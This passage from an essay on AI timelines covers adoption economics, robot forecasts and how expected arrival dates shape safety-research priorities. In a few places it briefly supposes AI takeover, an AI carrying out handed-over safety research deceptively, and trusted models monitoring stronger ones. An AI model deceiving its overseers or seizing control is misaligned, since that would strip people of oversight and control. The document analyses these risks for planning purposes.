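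Productivity may even fall at first. If ten of a firm's hundred employees spend a year redesigning its work around AI, measured output per worker drops by about 10% that year, because economic statistics do not count a better way of working as output. If the redesign later makes everyone 30% more productive, it was an excellent investment despite the initial drop. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

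The comparison with electricity also assumes that AI is the same type of technology. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) considers whether AI is more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it. The dynamo's effect lasted longer because it led to further inventions and new ways of organising work. The microscope improved research. If AI is mainly like the microscope, its most important effects could begin in a few laboratories, long before most firms have reorganised.

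Narayanan replies that adoption limits innovation, because AI has already learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers needed experience on real roads to improve them, and could only get it gradually. By this reasoning, slow adoption would also slow gains in capability. The argument is strongest for work such as nursing or management, where the useful experience is found inside organisations. It is weaker for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and a company can generate millions of practice problems.

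### Replies to the case for slow adoption

People who expect fast adoption reply that past technologies could not help to install themselves. A dynamo could not redesign the factory around it, but a sufficiently capable AI might learn a firm's procedures on the job, as a new employee does, adapt to the firm's existing software and fix whatever stopped people from using it. Competition between firms and between countries would add to the pressure to adopt it.

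This reply is plausible for systems that can replace a whole worker, but present systems mostly can't. It is also hard to test in advance, and Sarma and colleagues think the dispute may remain open until people can watch much more capable systems encounter these barriers. Even a perfect artificial employee would not remove the need for a licence or a court's ruling on liability, so the reply works better for office software than for medicine.

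AI companies can also use their own systems as soon as they build them. They need no regulator's approval to let a model write research code, and their staff are unusually willing to reorganise their work around it. AI research could therefore speed up greatly while the rest of the economy barely changed. Many forecasters have this possibility in mind. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes how the AI Futures Project and others moved their forecast dates earlier in November 2026 after METR's report on Anthropic.

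According to daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say it is hard to find middle ground with *AI 2027* because the two sides make fundamentally different assumptions about cause and effect in technology and society. Much of the disagreement is about whether a company can produce a far more capable system mostly through internal research. If it can, slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection against a dangerous capability.

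### What AI in use has shown so far

Narayanan's slides show how generative AI can be widely used but have a small effect on productivity. About 40% of American adults use it, but it accounts for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He estimates that this use raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saves about a quarter of those hours.

The LEAP panel forecasts that AI will assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. By the same calculation, if AI still saves a quarter of the time, the extra gain is 3.5% over about six years, or roughly 0.6% a year. However, this method counts only hours in which a person works with AI, so it misses the largest gains, which come when a system takes over a task completely.

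Experiments on particular tasks have had mixed results. In 2023, consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 completed more tasks and produced better work when the tasks suited the model, but did substantially worse than consultants without it when the tasks were beyond its abilities. In METR's randomised trial of early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster.

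That trial is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools are much better and METR's later study found a modest speed-up instead. The programmers' mistaken beliefs are still relevant, because many current claims about productivity, including those of Anthropic's staff, come from asking people how much AI helps them.

Faster coding also doesn't necessarily lead to more finished software. Studies in 2026 found that coding activity rose far more than releases. Perhaps capability was the limit, because much of the extra code was not good enough to use. Or the code may have been good enough, but adoption was limited because firms had not hired or reorganised the people who review code, test it and decide what to build. Counts of activity and releases can't show which explanation is right.

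Employment data have the same problem. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of Denmark by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found minimal effects on the labour market up to early 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect that result, but weak technology would also explain it. The AI systems of the time were weak by present standards, since GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on METR's tasks. The study is therefore poor evidence about how employers will respond to systems that can work for hours.

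To see how much one can learn from small economic effects, suppose someone assigns equal probability to three possibilities and then learns that AI has had little effect on output and employment by 2026.

| Possibility | Chance of seeing small effects if it is true | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is weak | 95% | 33% | 46% |
| AI is strong and adoption is slow | 90% | 33% | 44% |
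| AI is strong and adoption is fast | 20% | 33% | 10% |

Weak productivity figures count heavily against strong AI with fast adoption. They hardly change the relative probability of the other two possibilities, limited AI and strong AI with slow adoption, because both predict almost the same figures. Weak productivity is therefore not proof that AGI is far away or that slow managers are responsible for all of the delay.

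Places where adoption is not much of an obstacle, such as AI companies' own research, would provide better evidence. OpenAI had every reason to use its agents, but in March 2026 they completed few of its longer research tasks without help, so capability was clearly a limit there, as Marcus would have expected. By October, the share of these tasks they completed without help had more than doubled. If it keeps rising at that rate while national statistics stay flat, slow adoption will become a more likely explanation than limited capability.

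## Forecasts for robots

High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour both require machines that can do physical work, so when they arrive depends on robots as well as software. In the 1950s, experts expected robots to be cleaning floors and mowing lawns within a decade or two. Later roboticists made their forecasts with that error in mind, and they still disagree by decades.

### Moravec's ladder

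Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his forecast on computing power. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), he began with the retina, because scientists understand what it does well enough to compare it with a program. A thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, roughly ten times a second in each. Moravec knew from his own work on robot vision that one such detection takes an efficient program at least 100 instructions. The retina therefore does the work of

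10⁶ regions × 10 detections a second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions a second

The brain weighs 1,500 grams, about 75,000 times as much as the retina's 0.02 grams of processing circuitry. Multiplying the retina's processing rate by 75,000 and rounding up gives 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, instructions a second for the whole brain. A home computer of 2008 performed about 10 billion, so it had to become 10,000 times faster to match the brain, which Moravec thought would take 20 or 30 years.

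The weak step in this forecast is assuming that a gram of brain does as much computing as a gram of retina. But even a tenfold error would move the date by only the time it takes computer speed to double three or four times.

Moravec expected robots to pass through four levels, each comparable to an animal. He dated only the lizard and human levels, and the table spaces the other two evenly between them.

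| Level | Instructions a second | Due | Expected abilities | Robots in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 20 billion | 2010 | Vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages, taking out rubbish | Vacuuming is common, but no single robot does the whole list |
| Mouse | 100 billion | About 2020 | Improving at a job through reward and failure | Robots learn this way in laboratories, usually one task at a time |
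| Monkey | 5 trillion | About 2030 | Rehearsing in simulation, learning by imitation | Companies train robots by both methods, but the skills seldom carry over to new settings |
| Human | 100 trillion | 2040 | Abstract reasoning, and outperforming people at all work | Language models reason well, but no robot has a person's range of physical skills |

The lizard-level robot is 16 years late, and slow computers can't be the reason. A single AI chip in a data centre now does more than 100 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second, although these are not quite the same unit as Moravec's instructions. Moravec wrote that if robots still lacked some human or animal skill once computers matched the whole brain, his assumption that computing power was enough would be wrong. That assumption is now close to failing his test. Unlike Cotra's later anchors, his estimate left out the computation needed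 to learn a brain's skills.

### Moravec's paradox

Computers do arithmetic and formal logic easily, but programmers have struggled for decades to make them see, walk and grasp as well as a small child. This is known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec attributed it to evolution. Animals that couldn't recognise food or escape predators died, so hundreds of millions of years of selection made brains extremely good at perception and movement. Calculation didn't affect survival, and people are bad at it. He estimated that we spend minutes using hundreds of billions of nerve cells to do sums that a few hundred cells wired for arithmetic could do in milliseconds.

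The success of language models supports Moravec's paradox only in part. AI now solves very hard mathematical problems, while no robot can assemble a flat-pack dressing table, which fits the paradox. But the ability to recognise objects also evolved long ago, and neural networks became good at it years before they could write an essay. Moravec listed both recognition and navigation among the skills that evolution had perfected, yet navigation is what commercial robots now do best.

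The amount of recorded data about a skill seems to predict progress better than the skill's age does. People have published trillions of words and billions of photographs, but hardly anyone has recorded what a hand feels as it works. If missing data is the main obstacle, companies can pay to collect it, and when capable robots arrive depends on how quickly they do so.

### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, whose companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. The table lists some of the predictions with his assessments from *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026).

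| Prediction | No earlier than | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities | 2028 | Waymo, the market leader, served five major cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026 |
| A robot that carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | No dependable demonstration of even one |
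| A robot that can get around almost any American home | 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as an expensive product, 2035 as an affordable one | No laboratory demonstration |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 (and by 2040, he hopes) | Undecided |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 | Undecided |

Brooks concludes that he was, if anything, slightly too optimistic. But most of his predictions give just an earliest date, so they are wrong only if a robot arrives before that date. If nobody ever builds a robot that can care for elderly people, his prediction of "no earlier than 2028" will still be correct. His record is good evidence against the companies that promised these machines for the early 2020s, but it can't show whether to expect them in 2035 or 2075.

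Brooks also grades his own forecasts, which is difficult for driverless taxis. In 2018 he gave 2032 as the earliest date for a driverless service in a major city with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points. Waymo seems to offer something very like that already. Brooks discounts it because remote staff advise the cars in situations the software can't handle, and other people go out to fix minor problems such as a door left open. He has a point. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests for human confirmation at dark traffic lights that the staff fell behind and stationary taxis blocked junctions. Still, passengers travel in cars with nobody at the wheel, which is what most people in 2018 would have understood by a driverless taxi.

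In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks adds a forecast that is easier to prove wrong: "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036."

### Why touch might matter

Brooks gives his reasons in the essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). Developers of humanoids, robots with roughly human bodies, hope that a large network can learn dexterity from a vast number of examples, as networks did with speech, images and text. Brooks replies that engineers had prepared the data in each of those cases. Speech recognition, for example, uses signal processing that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs to understand a voice. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.

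People depend on touch to handle objects. A hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled and dropped matches and took four times as long. Tesla and the humanoid company Figure say they will train their robots mainly on video of people working, which does not record touch. Brooks concludes that humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years from their first profitable use.

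Some robot builders share Brooks's doubts. Cosima du Pasquier told an industry summit that humanoids have "a very, very big hill to climb" (Fortune, 2025), though her company makes touch sensors for robots. Brooks has a financial interest too, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid firms for investors.

The match experiment shows that touch makes people faster, but the woman still lit the match without it. A robot that takes four times as long as a person could still be useful if it works all night. Brooks's stronger example is reaching into a bag and picking out one object by feel, where a camera can't help. His argument also resembles an earlier one about language. Many researchers thought a machine could not master language without experience of the things words refer to, but language models did, and Brooks admits that their success surprised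 him.

### The 100,000-year data gap

The roboticist Ken Goldberg, in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), quantifies the shortage of data by estimating that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. A model trained on 12 trillion words gives a similar figure. Someone reading 240 words a minute without stopping would read about 126 million words a year and need about 95,000 years to finish.

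Robots need training data that pairs video with a record of every motor's movements. Companies collect this data by having people repeatedly steer robots through a task, such as folding a towel. The largest dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of data and had taken less than a year to collect. He writes that at that rate, a general-purpose robot would be 100,000 years away.

He doesn't mean this as a forecast, because companies can collect data faster. The table starts from a collection rate of one year of data per year in August 2025.

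| Growth in the rate of collection | Date when the total reaches 100,000 years |
|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 2041 |
| Doubles every six months | 2034 |

A fleet of a hundred thousand robots working 20 hours a day would be faster still, recording 83,000 years of data in a year. But customers won't buy that many until the robots are useful, which requires the data. Goldberg proposes starting with narrow jobs that are already profitable. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting over 100 million packages. However, sorting packages teaches a robot little about laundry, and language models' training data is valuable partly because it is so varied.

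Other sources also have problems. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but researchers can't yet recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images. Simulation works well for robots that walk or fly but badly for handling objects, because friction and tiny changes of shape are hard to model, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption that robots need as much data as language models. A robot built on a model that already recognises cups and understands "put it in the sink" has less to learn. Goldberg himself expects learned models to produce general-purpose robots eventually, and disputes only the date.

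### What general robot models can do

The Robot Report describes Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia as expecting humanoid robots to replace factory workers or serve as butlers within a few years. The case for expecting capable robots soon rests on robot foundation models, which developers train broadly and then adapt to particular tasks. Epoch AI describes several kinds. Physical Intelligence, Figure and Google DeepMind start with models that already connect images to language, and train them to produce movements as well. 1X starts with a model that generates video and works out which actions would bring about the scene it predicts. Skild AI trains in simulation on many different robot bodies.

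Broad training seems to help. The Toyota Research Institute compared a broadly trained model with models that each learned a single task, in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. The broad model did at least as well on nearly every task.

Epoch AI reviewed the best results available in early 2026:

| Task | Success rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Picking and moving goods in warehouses | Over 99% | Commercial use, in spaces arranged to suit the robot |
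| Plugging connectors into battery packs | 99% (the company's claim) | One factory job, at human speed |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | 95% | A one-hour unedited demonstration, about four times slower than a worker |
| Threading shoelaces | 83% | About five times slower than a person, with no test on other shoes |
| "Robot Olympics" tasks | 52% on average | Most tasks needed under nine hours of extra training data |
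| Assembling flat-pack furniture | No complete attempt | A robot positioned planks while a person did the screwing |

The Robot Olympics, devised by Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson, is a list of household challenges that an eight-year-old could do, such as using a key. Brooks cited it in September 2025 to show how far robots had to go. Within months, Physical Intelligence was succeeding about half the time on the tasks it tried. Its robot turned a key in a lock without force sensing, which is evidence against Brooks's view that progress requires touch sensing. But the company had apparently trained the robot on those particular locks, and did not show it using any others.

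Physical Intelligence also has the best results in unfamiliar homes. Its models have folded laundry and tidied up in houses, and with objects, that were not in their training data. Epoch AI considers their reliability reasonable and rates these two chores the closest to everyday use. Cooking is the furthest away, because some mistakes, such as burning the food, can't be undone. Even for laundry, nobody has shown that a robot can work the controls of an unfamiliar washing machine.

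These results are consistent with Brooks's statement that no laboratory has shown a robot that can get around almost any home. Folding clothes in a new room is much easier than climbing the stairs past a toddler and a pile of shoes.

How reliable a robot has to be depends on how bad its failures are. Moravec found that industrial customers rejected mobile robots that got stuck or ran over someone's foot after a month of perfect work, but accepted six months between problems. A household robot that did 30 jobs a day would need a success rate of about 99.99% to have an even chance of getting through six months, or about 5,400 jobs, without a failure. Epoch AI thinks 90% might be enough to sell a $20,000 robot that folds laundry and cleans, because a badly folded shirt does no harm. If the same robot carried pans of hot oil, it would need to come closer to six months between failures.

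### Robots in service

Most working robots are narrow machines. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate output for 2025:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
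| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |

These figures estimate production, not the number of robots in use. The fast growth in humanoids is a poor basis for forecasts, because it starts from a very small number and most buyers want them for research or publicity. Amazon has deployed over a million robots in its warehouses, but Epoch AI notes that most have little autonomy. In January, The Robot Report (2026) observed that companies had struggled to get any robots except vacuum cleaners into people's homes. 1X expected to deliver its first household humanoids to American customers that year.

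LEAP's panelists have forecast the spread of driverless cars, the most advanced robots now in public use. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, and the median expert expected 20% by the end of 2030, while the public expected 12%. The experts' median for 2027 was 7.3%, so the share would roughly triple every year until then and grow much more slowly afterwards.

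A superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gave 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030, which match a share that doubles every year from 0.27%. He and the experts nearly agree about 2030 but differ more than threefold about 2027, so the 2027 result will be an early test of how fast robots spread. He also warned that a serious accident could bring tighter regulation, and that a single year without growth would greatly change his forecast.

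### From one good robot to millions

A company can run copies of a trained software model wherever it has computers, but it has to build every robot. Denain and Rivière consider a scenario in which robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand becomes almost unlimited. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Each humanoid also needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into the force that moves a joint. The present supply of reducers would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any.

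Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Brooks mentions a chief executive who predicts humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030, or about 13 million robots. Even if production grew steadily to 10 million a year, factories worldwide would have made only about 7.5 million by then.

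Replacing physical labour would take longer. If robot production reached 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled annually, the total built would pass a billion in early 2037, nine years after the robots became capable. Billions of people do physical work, though each robot could replace more than one worker by covering more than one shift.

Price is a smaller obstacle to using robots than it might seem. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports Brooks's view that machines strong enough to lift real loads might become four times cheaper at most, while computers became many thousands of times cheaper. But Chinese firms have undercut the price of Boston Dynamics' four-legged robots by over 90%. Fortune (2026) reports that 1X rents out a humanoid for $499 a month. If the robot worked 20 hours a day, the rent would come to 83 cents an hour, far below any American wage. However, Brooks says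 current plans for home robots all involve a person controlling them remotely, whose wages would add to the cost.

Safety approval may take longer than cutting costs. Factory robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power. Doubling a robot's height makes it about eight times heavier and makes it fall twice as far, so it lands with about sixteen times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot, which would rule out most nursing. A commenter on his essay, apparently from the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, called 24 months a conservative estimate for a humanoid that could safely work beside people in industry. Wheels would avoid much of the problem, except on stairs.

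Robots also wear out and need repairs. A fixed machine can last well. One of Brooks's factory robots ran for 35,236 hours, equivalent to four years without a break. But a humanoid has many more joints that can wear out, and a household can't keep a technician on hand as a factory can.

### Whether AI would speed up robotics

All these delays assume that people do the engineering. Denain and Rivière explicitly leave out superintelligent AI directing the work and robots helping to build more robots. They expect robot labour to matter only after the first few waves of production, when enough capable machines exist to staff factories and collect training data.

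AI could help with the research much earlier. An accurate simulator of friction and contact would let robots practise faster than in real time, and close much of Goldberg's data gap without a fleet of robots. Writing one is largely a problem in physics and programming, where AI has improved fastest. AI might also design better touch sensors, or find ways to learn from far fewer demonstrations. Physical trials, safety certification and building the first factories would still take time.

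When capable robots arrive therefore depends partly on when AI can do research. If such AI arrives in the early 2030s, Brooks's forecast for 2036 could prove wrong within a few years, and the remaining delay would come mostly from manufacturing and approval. Robot labour would then become widespread around 2040, and the gap of more than fifty years between HLMI and FAOL in the AI Impacts survey would be far too long. If humans still do most AI research, robots will have to gather their data one job at a time, and people could still be doing most physical work well into the period from 2046 to 2076.

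## How an expected date changes the choice of safety research

People planning safety research have to choose projects before forecasters agree about software or robots. Forecasts affect that choice by changing their estimates of whether they can finish a project in time and how much difference the finished work would make.

### A rule for comparing programmes

A simple rule puts the value of a research programme at

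*V* = Σ *p*(*t*) × *L*(*t*) × *B*(*t*)

where the sum runs over the possible arrival dates *t*. *p*(*t*) is the probability that AI arrives on that date. *L*(*t*) is leverage, meaning how much a unit of safety work changes the outcome if it does. *B*(*t*) is the benefit of the programme if it is ready by then, and zero if it isn't.

Suppose two programmes cost the same and start in 2026. Programme A takes two years and has a benefit of 1. Programme B takes twelve years and has a benefit of 3. AI will arrive in 2029, 2036 or 2050, so A will be ready in every case but B only for 2050. With leverage set at 1 on all three dates, two invented forecasters get these results:

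| | Elsa | Farid |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival in 2029 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of arrival in 2036 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Chance of arrival in 2050 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Value of A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Value of B | 0.6 | 2.1 |

B is better whenever the chance of 2050 is above one-third, so Elsa should choose A and Farid should choose B. Elsa could raise her estimate from 20% to 30% without changing her choice. *Enough about AI timelines* argues that most changes in forecasts don't matter to anyone with a strong plan, and that is true of changes that don't cross such a threshold.

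Now suppose leverage is 1 in 2029, 2 in 2036 and 3 in 2050. For Elsa, A is worth 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.7, and B is worth 0.2 × 3 × 3 = 1.8. She still thinks AI will probably arrive before B is ready, but B is now slightly better than A.

She might also do A first and then B, which would be ready in 2040, ten years before a 2050 arrival. Delaney makes a similar point in *What timelines to act on*: people who prepare for early arrival can change plans if AI comes later, while people who prepare for late arrival may have no time to change. But doing A first delays B, which would be a year late if AI arrived in 2039. Some work, such as building a research community, also takes many years even if many people join at the end.

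### Whether early or late arrival gives more leverage

If AI arrives early, fewer people will have had time to work on safety, so each person's work should count for more. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a mathematical version of this argument. It assumes that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the work done. Going from 10 to 20 researcher-years then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so one extra year is worth ten times as much in the smaller field.

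He compares work aimed at early arrival (*S*, for soon) with work aimed at late arrival (*L*) by multiplying three ratios:

*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) × *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)

Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work will be, and *r* is the total work done by the time AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt counted arrival within 20 years as early and arrival in 20 to 70 years as late, and asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and that the late problem would receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as extra work on late arrival, even though early arrival was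 less likely.

His second model lets today's work attract more workers later. If a field grows by a constant percentage each year, making it 1% larger today makes it 1% larger on every future date. Because success depends on the logarithm of the work, that 1% is worth the same whenever AI arrives, and the advantage of early arrival shrinks. Only the work already done on each problem matters, and the median estimate was that the problem of late arrival had received three times as much. The value of work on early arrival relative to work on late arrival is therefore 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable.

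Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and thinks the truth lies between them. The inputs are old. If someone now thinks early and late arrival are equally likely but keeps the other estimates, the first model gives 15 to 1 in favour of early arrival and the second gives 3 to 1. But safety research has grown a great deal since 2015, so the estimates of how neglected each problem is have probably changed too.

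Delaney adds that researchers know more about AI that arrives early, because it will probably come from today's companies and methods. Late arrival has other advantages. Many people in the field are early in their careers and will have more influence later, there would be more time for international agreements that need many steps in sequence, and a future American government may be more willing to regulate.

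How dangerous someone thinks AI is also matters. A person who thinks disaster unlikely may expect it mainly if AI arrives unusually early, and should work on that case. A person who thinks disaster almost certain may see a real chance of success only if AI arrives late. Suppose a project raises the odds of a good outcome by a tenth, whenever AI arrives:

| | Chance of a good outcome without the project | Gain from the project |
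|---|---|---|
| Optimist, early arrival | 50% | 2.4 points |
| Optimist, late arrival | 95% | 0.4 points |
| Pessimist, early arrival | 2% | 0.2 points |
| Pessimist, late arrival | 40% | 2.3 points |

The optimist gets six times as much from the project if AI arrives early, and the pessimist gets more than ten times as much if it arrives late.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that most discussions leave out how good the future would be if safety work succeeded. Preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, is worth more if the people who keep control would use it well. The paper compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Two contributors, Mia and Will, estimated the chances of avoiding other failures, such as fewer than twenty people gaining control of nearly all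 the world's resources.

Mia's estimates imply that the future would be 29% more valuable with arrival in 2035 than in 2027, and Will's imply 54%, mainly because they expect a sudden early takeoff to concentrate power. Both rate 2045 below 2035, largely because they expect China to have more influence by then. The note lists 2035 as 93% more valuable than 2045 on Mia's estimates, but the correct figure is about 75%, because her four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14.

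Leaving aside how likely each date is, a researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point if advanced AI arrives in 2035 should focus on a 2027 arrival only if she could cut the risk in that case by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately meet this condition. It doubts that funders do, because billions of dollars are hard to spend well without time to train staff. For work on improving the future after humanity has avoided takeover, it tentatively favours focusing on an arrival more than ten years away, since a takeover is then less likely to make the work pointless.

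These numbers are very uncertain. Mia and Will say they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on another day. Their main point is that the calculation should include the value of the future. The earliest case is also now so close that a two-year programme begun today would finish too late for it.

*Timelines to what?*, an essay in the newsletter of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, shows how much a choice can depend on leverage. A student is considering a master's degree that would take up 2027 and 2028 and make her 40% more effective until 2036. If she plans around a single date, the end of 2033, the two options tie, because seven years of work without the degree achieve as much as five years at 1.4 times the effect.

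People will make important decisions about AI both before and after it arrives, so its arrival is not a single deadline. The essay puts 15% of the importance of those decisions before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and the rest later. By taking the degree, the student gives up the first 15 points and gains 40% of the next 45, which is 18, so the degree is worth taking. If work before 2029 has three times the leverage of work in the following eight years, she gives up the equivalent of 45 points to gain 18, and the degree is no longer worth taking. Any multiplier above 1.2 reverses the answer. The essay's figure of three comes from a survey question about something slightly different, and the essay says the figure may be completely wrong.

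### What the date leaves out

Two people can agree about the date and still have good reason to choose different research, if they disagree about what kind of AI will arrive. Gita's and Hugo's forecasts match for every year, with a median of 2036. They are choosing between a monitor for the reasoning that present models write out before answering and a theory of how to give goals safely to any machine that learns. The monitor has a benefit of 3 if the AI that arrives still reasons in readable text, and none if it doesn't. The theory has a benefit of 1 either way.

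Gita thinks there is an 80% chance that the system that arrives will be a descendant of today's language models and still reason in readable text. Hugo agrees with LeCun that human-level AI needs a different design, and puts the chance at 20%. The theory is worth 1 to both of them, but the monitor is worth 2.4 to Gita and 0.6 to Hugo. Both are choosing correctly given their beliefs, and a better forecast of the date would not settle their disagreement.

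The date when advanced AI is expected to arrive gives some evidence about its design. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that there were no large language models nine years earlier, so AI that arrives nine years from now may not resemble today's. Forethought suggests that present designs may be unusually safe, because models trained on human writing learn a lot about human values, which developers can build on. A system that had only learned to win strategy games would probably be much harder to make safe.

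The speed of takeoff matters for similar reasons. Many safety plans use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones and help with research. Each generation of models can help researchers check the next if takeoff lasts three years, but if it lasts three months, researchers will mostly have to rely on methods they prepared beforehand.

Forethought expects a slower takeoff if AI arrives late. Whatever makes AI hard to improve would delay its arrival and also slow its progress afterwards. AI will also probably automate software research, where feedback is fastest, before chip design and chip production, so a later takeoff may depend more on these slower processes. But a late takeoff could still be fast. For example, AI might arrive in 2045 because one missing idea took twenty years to find, then improve very quickly on the huge stock of chips companies had built in the meantime.

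People also disagree about whether there will be a clear warning, such as a serious but limited accident caused by an AI pursuing its own aims. Those who expect one have reason to prepare detailed proposals for when governments start looking for them, while those who expect none should choose work that helps even if governments never become much more worried than they are now.

### Handing unfinished research to AI

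The example gave programme B no value if AI arrives before 2038. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that this is a mistake, because AI systems could finish research that people had begun. Even a very incomplete line of research would give people something specific to ask future AI to pursue, so they would rely less on the AI's own judgement about what to study. His main examples are decision theory and agent foundations (the mathematical study of how a system with goals reasons and acts), which might take people decades to make useful.

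The rule shows how much of B's benefit has to survive for this to change a decision. If AI could deliver a fraction *f* of the benefit after an early arrival, Elsa's value for B, with equal leverage on all dates, becomes

0.6 + 0.8 × 3 × *f* = 0.6 + 2.4*f*

B is worth more than A, whose value is 1.0, if *f* is greater than one-sixth. Charbel-Raphaël, replying to Nesov, estimated that early arrival makes long-term research about a tenth as useful. If *f* is one-tenth, B is worth 0.84 and Elsa should still choose A. He added that work on existing systems and on policy may be a better use of the time, and that handing over a mistaken theory could entrench it.

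Nikola Jurkovic, another commenter, pointed out that AI companies' agents will probably pursue a line of research only if the companies' leaders respect it or let the agents choose for themselves. He concluded that researchers should put more effort into making their ideas credible and postpone projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering easy. John Wentworth replied that outsiders could use publicly available models without asking any company's leaders. Others doubted this, because companies may keep most of their computing power for their own research or stop selling their best models when these become too dangerous.

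Checking the results may be the hardest part of handing safety research over to AI. The people who most need the research are those who can't yet be sure their AI is trustworthy, and such an AI might do it badly or deceptively. Errors in a theory of safe goals may also be harder to catch than errors in a program, which tests often reveal, because a wrong theory may convince everyone who reads it. One commenter therefore suggested that developing ways to verify an approach is the most important work to do before the handover.

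*f* is the product of the chances of overcoming each obstacle. If there is a 50% chance that anyone assigns the work, a 60% chance that the AI finishes it in time and a 50% chance that people can tell whether it is right, *f* is 15%, just below Elsa's threshold. Nesov's argument is therefore strongest for research whose results are easy to check, such as a precisely stated mathematical question, and for theories that people have already made clear enough to hand over to an AI.

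### Spending now or later

Funders can invest their money and pay for more research later, but the research may then come too late. One simple model has a single funder who decides every ten years how much to spend on safety research. She knows neither when AI will arrive nor how much research it will take to make it safe. If she has paid for enough by then, she can use the remaining money for other good purposes. If she hasn't, everyone dies. The best rate of spending depends on her median date:

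| Median arrival | Best rate of spending |
|---|---|
| 10 years away | 5% of capital a year for a decade, then 1–2% |
| About 2050 | Rising to a peak of about 3% a year |
| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

The recommended spending rate is higher when arrival is expected earlier, but it never exceeds 5%, even when the median arrival date is only ten years away. This is partly because the model assigns value to leftover money. In an earlier version that assigned it none, the recommended rate was much higher. In the model, money also turns into research instantly, but in practice funders have to find and train people first.

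Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tentatively concluded that funders together should raise their spending from at most 3% of their capital a year to at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%. In most cases, they found that the best schedule was only 5% to 15% better than spending just the interest.

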